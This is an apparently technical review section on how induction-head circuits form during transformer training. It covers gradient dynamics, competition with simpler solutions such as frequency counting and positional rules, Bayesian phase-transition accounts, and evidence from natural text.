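At full strength, the circuit lowers the loss by 0.1 in every row. This resembles what Singh and colleagues saw when they fixed parts of the circuit at their ideal behaviour. With three parts, weight decay can also stop a useful circuit from forming. The strengths grow only if they start above $\kappa/g$, so with $\kappa = 0.005$ a circuit that starts at 0.01 fades away, even though at full strength it would lower the loss by more than ten times the weight-decay penalty.

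In the toy model, the same number $g$ sets both the final reduction in loss and the early growth rate. In a transformer, the two can depend on different quantities.

### A separate reward for copying

*Birth of a Transformer* identifies a reward like $h$ in the copying step of the induction head. Its artificial texts follow a table of character bigrams from Shakespeare, except after a few "trigger" characters. Within a text, the same character always follows a given trigger, but that character changes from text to text. A two-layer transformer predicted these following characters, after their first occurrence, with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all texts and 95% when the triggers varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

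The researchers then simplified the model, keeping many of its weights at random values. At the start of training, attention is spread almost evenly, so the second-layer head reads an average of the whole text. This average is a poor predictor, but it is still useful because when a trigger recurs, the right character is certain to have occurred before, while most others are no more common than usual. The head can therefore lower the loss slightly by raising the probability of the characters it reads.

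The researchers explain how the weights learn this by treating each weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of paired vectors. Suppose there are $N$ equally common outputs and the matrix starts at zero. A gradient step of size $\eta$ turns it into

$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} v_k\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top$$

Here $v_k$ is the vector for output $k$, $\mu_k$ is the average input when $k$ is the right answer, and $\bar\mu$ is the average input overall. Anything in the input unrelated to the answer, such as its position, has the same average in $\mu_k$ and $\bar\mu$, so it cancels out. Random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular, so one matrix can hold many pairs with little interference.

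Freezing different matrices early in training confirmed that the model has to learn copying first. The copying matrix learned the right pairs while attention was still random, but training the attention matrices achieved nothing while the copying matrix was frozen. Once copying was learned, matching was easier to learn than attention to the previous token. In an idealized setting with unlimited data, three gradient steps are provably enough to learn the circuit if they train copying, matching and previous-token attention in that order.

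This differs from the idea that previous-token heads form first because they help with n-grams. The artificial texts contain no patterns longer than a bigram, so a previous-token head is useful in them only for induction. In natural language, previous-token heads could form both because they help with n-grams and because they help with induction.

### How the first layer gets its signal

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) prove a result that closely matches the toy. In their main example, each sequence follows its own random Markov chain, where each token depends only on the one before, so no fixed bigram table can help.

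Their simplified transformer has two trainable matrices. One sets where the first layer attends by position and starts at zero. The other sets how the second layer matches tokens and starts with a weak preference, of strength $\beta_0$, for matching a token with itself. Apart from a correction that keeps the attention weights adding up to one, the push on first-layer attention from position $i$ to position $j$ is proportional to

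$$\beta_0\, g_{ij}$$

where $g_{ij}$ reflects how well the token at $j$ predicts the token at $i$. If $\beta_0$ is zero, the first layer receives no gradient, just like a part of the toy whose partner has no strength. If it isn't zero, the push is strongest towards the previous token. Information from further back can reach position $i$ only through that token, and some of it is lost at each step.

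Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the text switches from either token to the other with probability $p$, which varies between sequences. According to the formula, the push towards looking back $k$ positions is then the average of $(1-2p)^{k+1}$ over all sequences. If $p$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this average is 1/3 for one position back, 0 for two, 1/5 for three and 0 for four. The first layer should therefore begin to attend three and five tokens back as well, although only the previous token is useful.

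*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) derives the same pattern from a different simplified model, and reports that it appeared in the position weights of real two-layer transformers shortly before the induction head formed. This is good evidence that the simplified gradients describe something that happens in ordinary training, at least on such sequences.

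Nichani and colleagues prove that the loss comes close to its minimum when the sequences are long enough. They assume unlimited data, train the first layer before the second, and build in the copying step. They also assume that $\beta_0$ is positive, so their proof shows how a weak matching step makes the rest of the circuit grow, but not how that weak step arises from random weights.

Edelman and colleagues analyze a model that starts with no preference for matching a token with itself. With two possible tokens, the first gradient step strengthens such matches about four times as much as matches between different tokens. The previous position becomes dominant in the first layer only after the second step. Their proof that two steps are enough requires switching to particularly informative sequences for the second step.

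*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extends the convergence proof to a fuller transformer and to sequences in which a token depends on several earlier ones. A feed-forward network first learns which earlier tokens are informative. Each first-layer head then learns to attend to one of them, and finally the second layer's matching sharpens. *Birth of a Transformer* found almost the reverse order, so the order in these theories depends on what the researchers train, freeze or supply. We therefore can't tell from the proofs why previous-token heads become visible first in language models.

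### How simpler solutions delay the circuit

On the Markov sequences, Edelman and colleagues' transformers at first gave all tokens the same probability. They then learned to predict each token according to how often it had occurred in the sequence. After a long plateau, they switched abruptly to counting which tokens had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which requires the induction circuit.

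Edelman and colleagues tested whether the simpler intermediate solution helps or hinders learning the circuit by changing the training sequences so that token frequencies carried no information. Transformers trained on these sequences learned the circuit much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. They concluded that the simpler solution may delay the circuit, and a later workshop abstract of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* states that it does.

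A calculation for long sequences of two tokens suggests why. In the original data, both switching probabilities are random and independent. One way to make frequencies uninformative is to make the two probabilities equal:

| Predictor | Loss, original data | Loss, equal switching probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Token frequencies in the sequence | 0.56 nats | 0.69 nats |
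| Induction circuit | 0.48 nats | 0.50 nats |

Compared with assigning every token equal probability, the circuit lowers the loss by about 0.2 nats on both the original and the changed data. Once the model has learned the token frequencies, the circuit can lower the loss by only another 0.08 nats on the original data, compared with 0.19 on the changed data. Learning the frequencies therefore removes more than half of the circuit's benefit on the original data, and in the toy model a smaller benefit makes the circuit grow more slowly.

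The original data may also steer the model towards a simpler solution. The first gradient step on this data pushes the first layer towards attending to the current token instead of the previous one. Combined with a second layer that does not yet match anything, this gives exactly the frequency-counting solution. The push largely disappears when frequencies are uninformative. How long a model stays at the simpler solution also depends on its design. Edelman and colleagues' simplified model could represent that solution but spent little or no time there.

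*How Transformers Get Rich* analyzes a similar competition between induction and n-grams. Its training target mixes a fixed rule based on the last few tokens with a rule that requires induction. The model partly learns the fixed rule, stays on a plateau, then develops the induction head and converges. One reason for the delay is that the induction solution depends on products of several small weights, as in the toy model, while the fixed rule depends on fewer weights. The other is how much of the target each rule accounts for, which is closer to a measure of how much loss learning that rule removes.

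Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculate how much memorized knowledge slows the circuit. In their task, a model must complete a pair of tokens that occurred earlier. Many tokens have a usual partner, as "Alan" is often followed by "Turing", so the model can memorize it. A share $f_r$ of the queries involve tokens too rare to memorize. In a share $f_v$ of the others, the partner differs from the usual one. Once the model has memorized the usual partners, the gradient for the induction circuit is multiplied by approximately

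$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

This is the share of queries for which memorization gives a wrong answer or none. If both rates are 10%, the circuit keeps 19% of its gradient and would take about five times as long to form in the toy model. In Musat and colleagues' two-layer model, memorization was nearly complete before the three parts of the induction circuit had changed much.

In the cases so far, the gradient shrinks because the finished circuit removes less loss, but Musat and colleagues also found a case in which the gradient changes and the loss removed does not. If the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in the text instead of once, the early gradient is about $b$ times as large, as long as irrelevant pairs greatly outnumber relevant ones. A finished circuit can find the answer from a single occurrence, so the repeats don't increase the loss it removes. Bursts of repetition can therefore make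 the circuit form faster without making it more useful once formed.

These results rest on strong assumptions: the model has no feed-forward networks in the main analysis, the copying maps within each head are fixed, and all memorizable pairs are interchangeable. Under these conditions, Musat and colleagues prove that if training starts in a small set of interpretable directions, it never leaves that set. They don't prove that training from other starting weights moves towards this set, although it did in their experiments. When they restricted a model to four directions, three for induction and one for memorized pairs, it learned much like the unrestricted model.

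### Choosing between circuits with the same payoff

In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All three can solve Musat and colleagues' task, so the loss they remove doesn't explain why one forms rather than another. The starting weights determine which circuit forms, and a small change in them can lead to a different one.

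The starting strength of a circuit's own parts doesn't fully determine whether it wins. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 won only when a matching connection in the rival circuit in layers 2 and 3 also started out strong. Musat and colleagues suggest that this rival suppressed the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which would otherwise have won. The toy model leaves out such interactions because it contains only one circuit.

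*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a choice between induction and a positional rule. A trigger token occurs twice in each sequence, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In training, $\ell$ random tokens come before the first trigger, and another $\ell$ separate the first trigger and its answer from the second trigger. The answer is therefore always halfway between the start of the sequence and the second trigger, so a model can find it by position alone. Both rules predict the training data perfectly, but the positional rule fails when the two runs of random tokens differ in length.

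Kawata and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how varied the distances are. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of distance $\ell$, their measure is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

The model learns induction if $R$ is below one threshold and the positional rule if $R$ is above another. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers. $R$ is 1 with a single distance, 0.27 with distances spread evenly from 3 to 8, and 0.20 with distances spread evenly from 10 to 15.

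The positional rule needs a separate link between two positions for each distance, so varied distances divide its gradient among many links. Matching the trigger works at every distance, so all the sequences strengthen the same connection. Adding triggers has the opposite effect, because the model must learn a match for each one while the positional links stay the same. The model therefore learns whichever rule receives the more concentrated gradient, even though both lower the training loss equally.

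The theorem covers one layer, with the previous token supplied as part of the input, and one large gradient step for each of two matrices. A three-layer transformer with standard training showed a similar but less sharp transition. The theorem also requires the number of triggers to grow more slowly than the cube root of the vocabulary size, which is about 37 for 50,000 tokens. In ordinary text almost any token can be a trigger, so the threshold doesn't apply directly. Distances between repeats also vary widely there, which should make positional rules much less useful.

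### Trading loss against complexity

Weight decay gave the toy model a threshold because it penalized large weights. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives such a penalty for the first half of the circuit. It studies a single attention layer that must output the previous token at each position of a random sequence. The paper uses Bayesian statistics to find which attention pattern best balances fit to the data against a preference for small weights.

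Let $\rho$ be the attention weight on the previous token divided by the weight on any other position. In outline, the quantity to minimize is

$$S(\rho) = \frac{(\ln\rho)^2}{w} - P\,B(\rho)$$

where $w$ sets how freely the weights can grow, $P$ is the number of training sequences and $B$ is the improvement in fit per sequence. (In the full formula, $B$ also depends somewhat on $P$.) More data makes a good fit more valuable while the price of the attention pattern stays the same.

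The required $(\ln\rho)^2$ grows with sequence length. To put half of its attention on one of 25 positions, a head needs $\rho = 24$, for which $(\ln\rho)^2$ is about 10. With 1,024 positions, it is about 48. Lavie and colleagues estimate that the data needed grows roughly as $L(\ln L)^2$ for sequences of length $L$.

With standard attention, $S$ can have two minima, one near uniform attention and one for copying the previous token. As the amount of data grows, the copying minimum becomes the lower one, and the best attention pattern jumps to it. With five possible tokens and sequences of length 25, the jump happened at about 300 training sequences. Networks trained with the ordinary optimizer Adam closely followed the prediction. In linear attention, which omits the step that makes the attention weights add up to one, the copying pattern developed gradually.

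Lavie and colleagues connect their result to the abrupt formation of induction heads, but $P$ is the size of the training set, not the number of training steps. Their theory predicts which pattern the data favour, whether or not an optimizer reaches it. Their task also directly rewards copying the previous token, so it includes a reward like $h$ by design. The result therefore can't explain why a previous-token head would form if it helped only a later layer.

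Singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the local learning coefficient that Hoogland and colleagues tracked, makes a more general trade. For $n$ training samples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda\ln n$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a circuit lowers the loss by 0.01 nats per sample and raises $\lambda$ by 50. The circuit becomes worthwhile at about 55,000 samples, or at about 117,000 if it lowers the loss by only half as much. Language models train on far more data than that, so on this account even a very small payoff could justify a complex circuit. But the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and a real training run can fail to find a solution that such a learner would prefer.

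### Predictions tested on natural text

Most of these theories have support only from artificial sequences. *How Transformers Get Rich* includes experiments on natural-language training, and measurements described earlier bear on some of the other predictions:

| Prediction | Evidence from natural text |
|---|---|
| Models learn simpler predictors before induction | Hoogland and colleagues saw bigrams and longer n-grams come first |
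| Both halves of the circuit strengthen each other before it visibly works | Composition between the relevant heads rose thousands of steps before the induction heads' attention changed |
| Starting weights determine which heads form the circuit | Different heads took the same roles in Baker and colleagues' four runs |
| A larger payoff makes the circuit form sooner | Extra weight on repeated tokens did, but more repetition made the rise steeper without a detectable change in its start |
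| Simpler solutions delay the circuit | Edelman and colleagues leave this open |
| Varied distances favour induction over positional rules | Kawata and colleagues used only artificial sequences |
| The data needed for a previous-token head grows with context length | Lavie and colleagues leave natural text to future work |

In the toy model, a larger $g$ should make the circuit both start and finish forming sooner, which fits poorly with the evidence on repetition. This may be because more repetition increases the loss reduction from the finished circuit more than it increases the early gradient. The toy model also leaves out the noise in real gradients, so it can't explain the strong effect of batch size.

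A smooth curve doesn't rule out abrupt circuit formation, either. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to work out from examples which of three tasks applied. With one head per layer, accuracy rose in jumps as the model first ignored the examples, then used only their labels, and finally used whole examples. With several heads, accuracy improved more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly.

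A more direct test would measure the gradient itself in a language model early in training, before its induction heads form. Researchers could calculate how strongly texts with different amounts of repetition push the model's weights towards the circuit. They could then check whether this or the amount by which the finished circuit reduces loss on the same texts better predicts when the circuit forms.
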